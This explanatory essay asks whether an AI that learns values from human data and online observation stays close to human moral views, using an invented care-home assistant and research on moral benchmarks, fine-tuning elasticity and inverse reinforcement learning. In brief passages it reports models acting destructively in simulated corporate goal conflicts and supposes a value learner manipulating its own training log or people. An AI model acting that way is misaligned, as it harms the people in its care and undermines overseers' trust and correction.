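# Whether an AI that learns its values from people, and goes on learning from what they do, keeps values close to theirs

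## The agent, the claim and what it assumes

An artificial moral agent is an AI system whose choices follow a learned evaluation of what is better or worse to do, and not only a fixed task goal such as winning a game. Developers usually give such a system its first values by training it on text and other records that people made. If the system keeps learning while people use it, its values can keep changing for as long as it runs. According to one reassuring argument, a system that starts from human material and keeps learning from human conduct should stay near human morality.

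The emphasis on choice follows *Learning Machine Morality* (2023), a paper on building such agents, which treats morality as something shown in choices within a physical or simulated environment. An agent that talks well about ethics but chooses badly would fail by that measure. The paper leaves open which moral values a developer should put in. The argument for stability provides an answer of sorts, which is whatever values the people around the agent hold.

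### A care-home assistant

Suppose a care home uses an AI assistant to help staff plan the day. Before the home got it, a developer trained the underlying model on a vast body of human records, from nursing manuals to family quarrels on internet forums, in a first, large training run called pretraining. Nobody needs to write the model a rule about residents' dignity at this stage. To the extent that it learns to evaluate such things, it learns from how people write about them.

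The assistant is now in use. At a quarter past seven, Mrs Hale, who has dementia, refuses her shower. The carer can go ahead regardless, come back in an hour, or leave it for today. The assistant ranks these options on a tablet, the carer does what she thinks best, and the software logs her choice and the options it assumes she had. This log entry is an observed action. The logged options can easily be wrong. If two colleagues are off sick, the carer may not have been able to come back in an hour, in which case the entry misstates what she turned down.

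The software adjusts the assistant's evaluation after each entry or small batch of entries, which is called online learning. The learning rate sets how far one entry moves the evaluation. If the rate is tiny, a year of mornings like Mrs Hale's hardly changes the evaluation, while a large rate can let last Tuesday's shift outweigh most of the earlier entries.

The assistant's learned values are the evaluation it acts on, which is different from its knowledge of what people value. It could correctly predict that the night nurse will object to a locked door and still rank the locked door first. A commenter on Michele Campolo's *Free agents* (2023), an essay on AI systems that revise their own values, recalls similar stories about attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others. In these stories, the sociopaths learned to understand ordinary people's values better and used that understanding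 to manipulate them. So watching the staff has to change what the assistant itself ranks first, not just improve its predictions of what they will do.

Value drift is a lasting increase in the distance between the learned values and a stated reference. An increase that disappears the following week is not drift. The reference needs to be stated because choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion about whether the values have drifted.

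### Three things that "near" could mean

One could ask whether the assistant stays near what the staff do, what they judge right, or what they would judge right on reflection, with more facts, more time and a hearing for everyone the decision touches. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Alignment*, quote the best-known description of that last standard, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2004 as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", followed by several further idealisations. They also quote Iason Gabriel and colleagues (2024), who ask whether an assistant should follow instructions based on mistaken information, or whether it might do better to learn the user's preferences or values. For example, a carer who falsely believes that Mrs Hale refuses only strangers might tell the assistant to book the shower for seven, an instruction that the carer's own values would not support.

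Some invented figures illustrate how much the three can differ. A researcher takes 100 refused showers from the home's log. The staff went ahead in 40 of them. Interviewed later in a quiet room, the same staff say that going ahead was right in 15. After discussing the cases with residents, relatives and a doctor, they say so in only 5. When the researcher runs the same 100 cases through the assistant, it ranks going ahead first in 12 of them on its first day and in 36 after six months of online learning.

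| Reference | Cases for going ahead | Assistant's distance on day one (12) | Distance after six months (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff do | 40 | 28 | 4 |
| What staff judge right | 15 | 3 | 21 |
| What they judge right after reflection | 5 | 7 | 31 |

Anyone who measures against conduct will report that the assistant has learned its job. Anyone who measures against judgement will report serious drift, and both will be reading the same six months correctly. (Counts are also a crude ruler. Two evaluators can each approve 15 cases out of 100 and, if they approve different ones, disagree about 30.)

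"Human moral views" here means what people judge right or wrong when they stop to reflect, not how they act. Reflection comes in degrees, from thinking something over in a quiet room to the ideal reflection Yudkowsky describes, and an argument that holds for the first may not hold for the second.

A reference also needs a date, because people's judgement can change. Suppose that a new manager persuades the staff that going ahead is right in only 3 of the 100 cases, while the assistant still approves 15. The assistant has not drifted from the staff's judgement before she came, but it is 12 cases away from their judgement now because theirs has changed.

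None of these distances measures whether the values are good. Campolo, an independent researcher on AI alignment, introduces his work by asking how someone in the year 1500 could make an AI that can say, and convincingly explain, that witch hunts are a terrible idea, when many people nearby seem to think the opposite. An agent that closely tracked the conduct and opinion of that society would have failed. One that tracked its reflective judgement might have succeeded if people in 1500 would have changed their minds given more facts and more time, but that is a large assumption.

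### Where the idea comes from

No single text sets out the whole argument for stability, and most of the people who wrote down parts of it were arguing for something else.

One part comes from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act morally. *Artificial moral agents*, an overview chapter, describes machines that apply moral principles and machines that reason from cases. The principles could be utilitarian, which concern results, or deontological, which concern duties, for example. Don Howard and Ioan Muntean's approach is close to the case-based one. The agent in their paper *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, from the proceedings of a 2016 symposium, starts with moral data "describing typical behavior of humans" and a set of dispositional traits. From these it learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation,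 it is supposed to predict a behaviour consistent with its training set. Howard and Muntean propose training it by neuroevolution, which develops artificial neural networks by varying them and keeping the better performers. In their fuller account, *Artificial Moral Cognition*, the agent also looks for moral patterns in collected data on human behaviour.

This is where the stability argument gets its picture of an agent that learns morality from examples of human conduct. Such an agent can easily mistake what people do for what is right. If it treats typical behaviour as moral data, then in a home where staff typically press on with the shower, it learns that pressing on is acceptable.

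A way to keep learning came from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. His agent does not have one settled utility function, that is, one rule that assigns a number to each outcome. As *Value learners and wireheading*, a later forum discussion, summarises the design, the agent has a probability distribution over many utility functions and rules for updating that distribution from its history of observations and actions. It then picks the action with the highest expected value:

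expected value of an action = sum over all candidates U of (probability of U given the history) × (value of the action according to U)

With two candidates, the care-home assistant is enough to show how this works. Under a "refusal-first" function, going ahead with the shower scores −10 and coming back later scores +5. Under a "schedule-first" function the scores are +4 and −1. If the assistant gives refusal-first a probability of 0.7, going ahead is worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 4 = −5.8 and coming back is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.2, so it recommends coming back. Suppose that months of rushed mornings push the probability of refusal-first down to 0.2. Going ahead is now worth 1.2 and coming back 0.2, and the recommendation flips. Neither utility function changed; only the weights on them did. Everything therefore hangs on the rule that turns observations into weights, and an agent of this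 kind stays near human values only if that rule reads human choices well. (Inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of what someone values from what they choose, is the usual name for that problem.)

An older argument for stability rests on different grounds. Hibbard, who works on the mathematics of rational agents, reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber analysed agents that could rewrite their own code. Schmidhuber concluded in 2009 that an agent of this kind would reject any rewrite of its utility function that clashed with the one it already had. Such agents would stay stable by not learning new values, so they would keep bad values as firmly as good ones. This idea also conflicts with value learning. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that a value learner already has values while it is learning others, which makes learning values unlike learning facts. Its existing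 values can affect how readily it takes on new ones, and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process if it can. An assistant with a strong built-in preference for punctual showers might, in the worst case, arrange the rota so that the log mostly records punctual showers.

Campolo (2026) makes the claim about human data mostly as an aside. His main thesis is that certain agents, given enough knowledge and reasoning, come to act morally because of that reasoning. He adds that in practice any artificial agent starts with some biases that people chose, and acquires more from data that came from humans or from machines that had themselves learned from human data. He expects these biases to make the agent more likely to favour reducing suffering than increasing it. That would be a good tendency, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that the agent's values stay close to those of any particular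 person.

Inheriting people's values can also look worrying. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, calls the idea a mistake, partly because machine learning systems "will copy and likely magnify the biases" of whoever supplies the training set. The stability argument relies on copying, which is a problem only where the people copied fall short of their own moral views. Magnifying is worse because the system then departs even from how those people act, as the assistant in the example above would if it ranked going ahead first in 55 cases instead of the 40 that match the staff's conduct.

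### The argument and its seven conditions

In this argument, the agent starts with values close to human moral views. Each observation pulls its values towards those of the people it observes, who by and large act on human moral views. So its values never move far from those views, and if something does shift them away, later observations bring them back.

For that to go through, a good deal else has to be true. In the care home it comes to this:

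1. The starting values are near human moral views. On its first morning the assistant already gives Mrs Hale's refusal roughly the weight that carers, on reflection, think it deserves.
2. Each update moves the learned values towards what the assistant observes. When a carer chooses to come back in an hour, coming back rises in the ranking, and nothing in the software turns the lesson round.
3. Actions reveal moral views. The carer who goes ahead does so because she judges it right, and not because she is six showers behind.
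4. Those views change slowly relative to the updating. If the staff rethink their attitude to bed rails, the assistant catches up before they rethink it again.
5. The agent does not move the people it observes. The carers choose as they would have chosen with no ranking on the tablet.
6. The observations are representative, and new learning does not erase old. The log covers nights, weekends and the residents who never complain, and a month of winter flu does not overwrite what the assistant had learned about ordinary mornings.
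7. Nothing else changes the values. In particular, the assistant's own reasoning about what matters does not shift its rankings independently of what it observes.

The seven assumptions do not all matter equally. Good starting values and good updating can partly substitute for each other. Poor starting values may be corrected if the updates work well for long enough, and excellent ones will last a long time, whatever the staff do, if the learning rate is close to zero. But as Armstrong points out, bad starting values can distort the updating itself, which limits how far updating can make up for them.

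No part of the learning process can substitute for the link between people's actions and their moral views. In the invented figures, that link is the condition that failed. The updating worked and moved the assistant from 12 to 36, which is 4 cases short of what the staff actually do. More observations of the same kind would have closed that gap and moved the assistant even further from what the staff believe.

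The assistant's influence on the staff can also spoil the measurement. If carers start to follow the tablet, their choices feed back into the assistant's training data. The choices in the log will then match the assistant's, and its distance from the carers' conduct will look small even if they have all moved far from where the carers began.

Together, the conditions support the conclusion, but the values could stay near human moral views even if some conditions fail, because errors sometimes cancel. A developer can also add an anchor, which is anything that pulls the learned values back towards a fixed reference, such as a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. An anchor would have kept the assistant closer to 12 through six months of rushed mornings, but it would have done so just as firmly if the staff had spent those months learning to treat Mrs Hale better.

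## The values an agent starts with after training on human data

The argument for stability depends on the care-home assistant having roughly the right values before it watches its first shift. Any moral sense it has by then comes from pretraining, in which the underlying model learns to predict text, and from the shorter rounds of training that developers add afterwards.

### From predicting text to judging conduct

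Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare a language model to a die with billions of sides, each labelled with a possible next word. Probable words get more sides. The model rolls the die, adds the word to the text and starts again. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

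Suppose a forum post reads "they dragged my mother into the shower while she screamed, and I thought it was", and the next word is "cruel". A model that gave "cruel" a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3 (in natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.5. Over many such passages, none of which need to be labelled as moral examples, a model predicts better if it tracks whatever makes people write "cruel" rather than "necessary", such as whether the person refused and whether anyone got hurt.

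There is some evidence that models trained on human data start with values similar to people's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of models' internal representations. These representations arrange actions in ways that fit human perceptions of right and wrong. Researchers can also use a simple linear rule to recover the "moral foundations" of moral psychology from them, including care, fairness and loyalty. The review also lists weaknesses in the models, such as a tendency to change their justifications depending on who seems to be asking.

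But in pretraining, the penalty falls just as much when the model correctly predicts a bully's next sneer. A model that predicts well learns to represent both the carer who regrets the forced shower and the colleague who jokes about it, and the penalty doesn't determine which of the two it should act like. Developers partly determine this in post-training, when they further train the model on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

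*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a close relative. A third of the prompts asked whether reporting the crime was right, a third asked whether people do report it, and a third asked the model, "Do you report it in that situation?" On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time to the questions about what is right and what they would do, but only about half the time to the question about people. Their stated choices matched their answers about what is right, not their predictions that people would often protect a friend.

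This finding mildly supports the stability argument, because it puts the agent's starting values closer to what people judge right than to what they do. The paper's comparison of differently post-trained versions of one model family suggests that post-training may account for part of the result. However, the models only answered a question about reporting a friend and did not face a real decision about it.

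Models' choices match their stated values less well. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values in ten models' responses to 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit with the values the same models gave on a standard questionnaire, and found a correlation of 0.3. The correlation for the 55 people in the study was 0.4, so people show a similar mismatch. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that asking for explicit reasoning first does not close the gap. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap widens sharply once a model works as an autonomous agent. In simulated corporate settings, models with good scores on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when goals conflicted.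 A good score therefore shows that the assistant knows what carers think about forced showers, but is weaker evidence about which option it will put first on the tablet.

### How closely the verdicts match

Two projects from 2021 set the pattern for measuring the values a model learns from human data. ETHICS is a collection of short scenarios with human verdicts, and researchers score a model by how often it matches them. Delphi was a model trained directly on crowdsourced moral judgements. It did well on new cases but also inherited the crowd's biases.

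Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 ETHICS items whose answers seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on facts or wording. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item and gave a reason, as did seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89% of items. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. The two measures differ, since a majority verdict is steadier than one person's, but they suggest that these models have little room to improve on short, clear cases.

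The models' reasons matched the annotators' less well. In one item, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car". The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the items about excuses, the annotators' most common label was "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models' was "morally wrong" (57%). When choosing among moral principles for these items, annotators cited promise-keeping most often, and models cited it far less.

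The significance of the difference between models' and people's choices is debatable, because people also disagree with each other about why an act is wrong. On everyday wrongs, the overlap between the principles that two annotators picked averaged only 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. The overlap between an annotator and a model averaged 0.35. The models' consistent preference for certain principles is better evidence of a real difference than the low overlap is, and it could matter in practice. For example, if a carer promised Mrs Hale that she would not have a shower before breakfast, an assistant that considers only harm and disrespect may find nothing wrong with giving her a gentle shower before then, even though this breaks the promise.

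Schröder and colleagues tested whether models' moral ratings still match people's when a small change in wording changes the meaning. They took 30 scenarios from earlier psychological studies, altered a few words (in one case a single letter), and had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered set from −4, extremely unethical, to +4, extremely ethical. The ratings of four models correlated with the average human ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones.

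| Scenario, with the change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models tested were already old in 2025, and newer ones may well treat a shave as harmless. Some of the altered scenarios are also very odd, such as one in which a man stops his wife from meeting aliens. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about near-perfect correlations on familiar material, which a model can get by recognising phrases.

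Training on human data also affects how the assistant will learn later. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023), simulated agents chose repeatedly among short descriptions of actions, with human moral ratings as the reward. Each agent had a fixed sense of which actions resemble each other, and the closer that sense was to people's, the faster the agent learned and the fewer harmful actions it took while learning. This is because an agent applies feedback on one action to others it regards as similar. An agent that treats "to shame him" as similar to "to shave him" will apply what it learns about one to the other. The assistant therefore starts with a sense of which actions are alike as well as judgments about them, and if that sense is faulty, it can apply a correct observation to the wrong actions.

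Agreement drops on harder questions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement with human choices, at 0.65. Claude 3 Haiku, another older model, agreed less often (0.45) but came closer to reproducing people's hesitation in ambiguous cases. If people split 55 to 45 on a question, an agent that always sides confidently with the majority gets a perfect agreement score but doesn't reflect how divided people are.

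### Whose views the data carry

All these scores depend on whom the researchers asked. Machidon and colleagues' five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and Schröder and colleagues' raters all lived in the United States.

A wider reference exists for one narrow subject. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions, from people in 233 countries, about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations. For each one he worked out how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people at risk, swayed its choices. He then measured the distance between those nine numbers and the human ones. Larger models came closer, but slowly:

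distance ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.10

Each tenfold increase in parameters cut the distance by about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation between models.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite trend. The study tested models on 116 moral vignettes that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight than the Americans did on care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, and within each company's range the larger models were further from the American average. The two findings are compatible, because a model can move towards the world's pooled opinion on car crashes while moving away from the American public's opinion on loyalty.

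An average of people's opinions may also match no group's view. Suppose that people in one town, on reflection, approve of going ahead with 10 of 100 refused showers. In another town, where a family's wish to see a parent clean counts for more, people approve of 50. The average is 30, which is 20 cases away from both towns. Now suppose that nine-tenths of the training text comes from the first town and that the model simply averages the views in that text (a crude assumption). It will approve of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 showers, which is 4 cases from the first town's view and 36 from the second's. A researcher who recruits annotators only in the first town will report a close match.

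Real models do seem to lean towards one community's values. The survey of agentic models describes their moral judgement as narrowly anchored in Western and English-language views. The whistleblowing study found that models recognised loyalty in other people but largely disregarded it in their own answers. In parts of East and South Asia, where duties to relatives carry more moral weight, this would look more like a foreign habit than good judgement.

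Replacing an American model with a Chinese one would have made almost no difference to the care home. Five of Huang and colleagues' ten models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and their choices correlated with each other at close to 1.0. Between pairs of people, the correlation ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some people in that small sample had almost opposite priorities, so a single profile shared by ten models must be far from some of theirs.

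### Asking models what matters

Campolo, whose essay on self-revising agents came up earlier, took a more direct approach and asked several models what matters. He did this between August and December 2025 and added a few results in April 2026. The models included Gemini 3, Grok 4 and a lightly restricted version of the open model Mistral. His longer prompts told the model to take on the persona of a rational, unbiased philosopher or observer of the universe, reason from first principles and question its own assumptions. The replies converged on consciousness, suffering and wellbeing. When he offered a choice of ethical theories, the models favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

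The models answered differently when he changed the prompt. They tended to give existentialist or nihilistic replies to the bare question "Does anything matter?", and they argued for nihilism at length when he asked them to. When he told them to answer as the average philosopher, virtue and justice became more prominent in their answers.

Campolo favours the explanation that the models reach these conclusions by reasoning, to some extent, about how the world works. Training on human approval may also explain them. Raters who compare "suffering matters" with "nothing matters" will probably prefer the first, and a model trained on their preferences will produce it however it reasons. Campolo doubts that this is the main cause. The version of Mistral he used gave much the same answers as the other models, though its makers had evidently not trained it to be harmless in the usual way, since it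 will explain how to build a bomb. He also thinks the word "consciousness" appears too rarely in approval training for the models to have picked it up there. He concedes that a proper test would need models with no post-training, and he describes his 20 to 30 exchanges as preliminary.

Both explanations predict the same answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that reasons independently would give the humane answer 90% of the time, and a model that merely learned what raters like would give it 80% of the time. Someone who thought independent reasoning was 20% likely should, after seeing the humane answer, think it 22% likely. Asking more models adds little if they resemble each other as closely as Huang and colleagues' ten did, because their answers are then nearly one observation repeated. The prompts also influence the answers. In Campolo's main example, Gemini 3 first wrote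 its own prompt for impartial reasoning, and that prompt already listed "the minimization of suffering" among its sample conclusions.

None of this weakens the claim that the starting values are near human ones. If human writing and raters' preferences led the models to answer that suffering matters, the models are close to human views in the way the stability argument requires. But their answers aren't evidence that those views are correct, since raters in Campolo's year 1500 could have trained a model to defend witch hunts just as calmly.

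### How firmly the start holds

An agent's starting values matter less if a few weeks of new data can erase them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* using fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. They found that models are hard to move away from their pretrained behaviour and easily return to it, a tendency they call elasticity.

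Their first experiment compared the two directions. They split a fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts, trained a pretrained model on each part in turn and saved a snapshot after each. The snapshots then answered fresh prompts, and the researchers trained later snapshots on earlier ones' answers (backward) and earlier snapshots on later ones' answers (forward). The training loss, or average penalty for prediction errors, was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though the narrowest margin was 0.1719 against 0.1721. For Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 from the third snapshot back to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. This suggests that going back was easier, but loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty here because the two directions use different target texts and one may be more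 predictable.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour (safe answers in one task, positive film reviews in the other), then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples had the best scores at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below those of models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpreted as the models returning close to their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

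Their explanation treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. When new data disturb the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

(size of dataset) × (loss of fit to it) ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, a small disturbance damages the fit to the fine-tuning data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical weakness. They also did not follow any model through all of pretraining and alignment, and the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for today's leading systems.

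Later work has mostly refined the idea. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends it to single training examples, and argues that those furthest from the model's predictions contribute most to the slide back towards pretraining. For the assistant, those would be the log entries it predicted least well. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) qualifies the original account. The researchers trained a small model one way and then the opposite way, until its behaviour scored the same as at the start. They still found traces of the first round in the probabilities the model gave to that round's texts, so a model that seems to have returned to its starting point may retain some effects of the training in between. A pull towards pretraining cannot explain those traces by itself.

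If online learning works on the assistant as fine-tuning did on these models, then pretraining creates a pull back toward the assistant's starting values, without anyone having to design it. This helps when those values are good. It would have slowed the assistant's drift during the six months of rushed mornings and brought it back sooner in a quieter spell. In the second town, the pull works against the staff because the assistant starts at 14, when people there would on reflection approve 50. Its first months of accurate observations go toward overcoming that pull, and it moves back toward 14 whenever the log has few entries.

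Even good initial values may be less secure than they look, because the anchor keeps the model close to its pretrained behaviour, not to what it learned in post-training. If much of the assistant's consideration for Mrs Hale came from post-training, it was learned from the smaller dataset and will be lost first. The behaviour that remains is closer to what people write when nobody is rating them, including what they write in family quarrels.

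## How an observed action changes the agent's values

Mrs Hale, a resident with dementia, asks a carer when her husband is coming to see her. He died four years ago. The carer can tell her so, which she will hear as if for the first time, or say that he'll be along later. The assistant logs the carer's choice as an observed action. If online learning works, that entry has to change the assistant's learned values by some amount, despite any opposing influence from pretraining.

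### One comforting lie

In the simplest version, the assistant starts with two hypotheses about what the carer values: either honesty matters more to her than sparing someone pain, or it matters less. Under the first, the truth scores 1 and the lie 0, and under the second these scores are reversed. Suppose that after pretraining the assistant gives the honesty hypothesis a probability of 0.9.

It then has to guess what the carer could have done and what she knew. A new carer who thinks Mr Hale is alive hasn't lied when she says he'll be along later. Her answer gives no information about how she weighs honesty against comfort, and neither does the answer of a carer whose manager has forbidden staff to mention the death. Suppose for now that the carer knew he was dead and was free to say so.

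The next step is to work out how probable her choice was under each hypothesis. The usual tool is the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always:

probability of choosing option a = exp(β × value of a) / sum over all options b of exp(β × value of b)

The number β measures how reliably people pick what they value most. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best option. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) use the same formula, which they call Luce's choice rule, to model how children might learn morality. With β = 1, a carer who values honesty more than comfort tells the truth with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and lies with probability 0.27. For a carer who values comfort more, these probabilities are reversed.

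Bayes' rule combines these figures with what the assistant believed before:

new probability of a hypothesis = (probability of the choice under that hypothesis × old probability) / (overall probability of the choice)

When the carer lies, the probability of the honesty hypothesis falls to (0.27 × 0.9) / (0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.1), or about 0.77. Longer sequences are easier to follow using odds. The assistant starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honesty. Each lie divides the odds by e (about 2.72), and each truth multiplies them by e.

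| What the assistant has seen | Odds on honesty | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9 | 0.9 |
| One lie | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| Two lies in a row | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Three lies in a row | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Seven truths and three lies | 491 | 0.998 |

Three lies and no truthful answers are enough to reverse the assistant's opinion of what the carer values. Three lies among ten answers barely count, because a carer who puts honesty first would lie about 27% of the time anyway. If the assistant uses the probabilities it assigns to the carer's values as weights on its own, as Dewey's value learner does, then telling the truth is worth 0.9 to it at the start and 0.31 after three lies, and its recommendation reverses at the third lie.

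The effect of seeing people lie depends heavily on how sure the assistant was about honesty beforehand. If it started with a probability of 0.99 for honesty, five lies in a row would bring that probability below one half. If it started at 0.999, it would take seven, and if it started at exactly 1, no number of lies would be enough. So a developer who wants the assistant to keep learning from the staff has to leave it some doubt about what pretraining taught it.

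The assumed β matters as much. At β = 3, a carer who values honesty lies only 5% of the time, and one lie lowers the agent's probability that the carer values honesty from 0.9 to 0.31, as three lies did before. At β = 0.1, one lie lowers it only to 0.89. The Bayesian calculation has no separate learning rate, so in this example β sets how far each lie moves the probability. The log does not show β, so the developer has to assume a value or estimate it from other choices.

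Doubt about the options also shrinks the update. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the manager has banned the subject, in which case any carer would lie. A lie then has a probability of 0.63 under the honesty hypothesis and 0.87 under the other, and honesty slips only from 0.9 to 0.87. An assistant that has never considered the ban would count three forced lies in full and go down to 0.31. (It would make a similar mistake if Mrs Hale asked three times in an hour and got the same answer each time. The formula treats the three answers as independent evidence, when the carer may have decided only once.)

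### Copying, and learning in small steps

An agent could instead copy what carers do without inferring their values. If carers told the truth in seven cases out of ten, a copier would either tell the truth at the same rate or always tell it, since most of them did. It needs no β, no candidate values and no guess about what the carer knew. But suppose a resident without dementia asks whether her scan found anything, and the log has no such case. A copier can only go by surface resemblance to earlier cases, while a value learner can apply the weight it gives to honesty, though it may do so wrongly.

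Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think children have to solve the same problem, since no child sees every combination of people whose interests might clash. The learner in their model watches people trade one person's welfare against another's and uses Bayes' rule to infer how much weight each person puts on six kinds of relationship: oneself, kin, one's own group, people one has exchanged favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and everybody. It also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so a few observations of one member help it estimate the weights of the others.

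The researchers ran this learner on a simulated society of 20 agents, with 500, 1,000 and then 2,000 observations. It quickly worked out the weights of its own kin and group, who supplied most of its observations, but stayed much less certain about outsiders. The simulation shows that this way of learning can work when the learner's assumptions are true of the society it watches. It doesn't show whether children learn this way. In the care home, an assistant that mostly sees the day shift can form firm views about the night shift by assuming that the two are alike.

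Large neural networks rarely keep an explicit list of hypotheses. They hold one current setting of their parameters, and training nudges it in the direction that would have made the observed choice more probable. This is a gradient step. In the example, let a single number w stand for how much more the assistant values the truth than the lie. The Boltzmann model, with β = 1, predicts the truth with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and each observation changes w by a fraction of the prediction error:

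new w = old w + learning rate × (observed − predicted probability of the truth)

Here "observed" is 1 for a truth and 0 for a lie. If w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, three lies in a row lower w to 0.02, which is close to indifference, and seven truths then raise it to 1.25. If the same ten answers come in the opposite order, the seven truths raise w to 1.73 and the three lies then lower it to 0.55.

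The Bayesian agent finishes at 0.998 in both cases because it weighs all ten answers equally. The gradient learner gives more weight to recent answers. It also keeps no separate record of how much evidence supports its current w, so at a fixed learning rate a w of 1 is as easy to shift after ten years of observation as after one day. It therefore responds quickly to a real change in the staff's views, but also to a temporary lapse. The Bayesian agent responds slowly to both. Once at 0.998, it would need to see seven more lies in a row before that probability fell below 0.5.

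### Altruism learned from two groups of players

Researchers often use gradient steps to do inverse reinforcement learning. This produces a reward function, which scores each situation by how good it is. An experiment on altruism is one of the few that did this with real people and with a value that most people would call moral.

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected more altruism from the Latino group. Participants played a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two chefs each try to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove, but the other chef had to walk much farther and called for help whenever it passed empty-handed. Participants didn't know that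 the other chef was a computer program. They could help it by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, which left them less time to make their own soup.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but it is less than half the standard deviation within either group, so the groups overlapped heavily. About 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues say gender may have affected sharing. The experiment can therefore show that an agent picks up a difference between the two groups, but not that culture caused it.

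Oliveira and colleagues cut the first-round games into 2,958 short episodes, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they put it down, and trained one reward function on each group's episodes. They described the game to the learner with 18 numbers, such as the chef's distance from the stove and whether an onion lay on the bridge. During training, they repeatedly compared how often people ended up in each situation with how often an agent pursuing the current reward function would, and adjusted the function to narrow the gap. For comparison, they trained two more functions, one on episodes in which players always shared and one on episodes in which they never did.

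They calculated a sharing ratio by dividing the average reward along a path that ends in giving the onion away by the average reward along a path that ends in putting it in one's own pot. The ratio was highest for the always-sharing agent, followed by the agent trained on Latino players, the one trained on White players and the never-sharing one. The agent trained on Latino players also had a higher ratio than the one trained on White players in six new kitchen layouts, without further training.

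In a harder test, the researchers moved the agents from the kitchen to a task about giving money. At each of 100 steps, an agent with a regular income could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers reused two of the learned rewards, treating "the other chef has an onion" as "the other agent has the resource".

| Agent trained on | Reward when the other has the resource | Reward when it has the resource itself |
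|---|---|---|
| Players who never shared | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Players who always shared | 1 | 1 |

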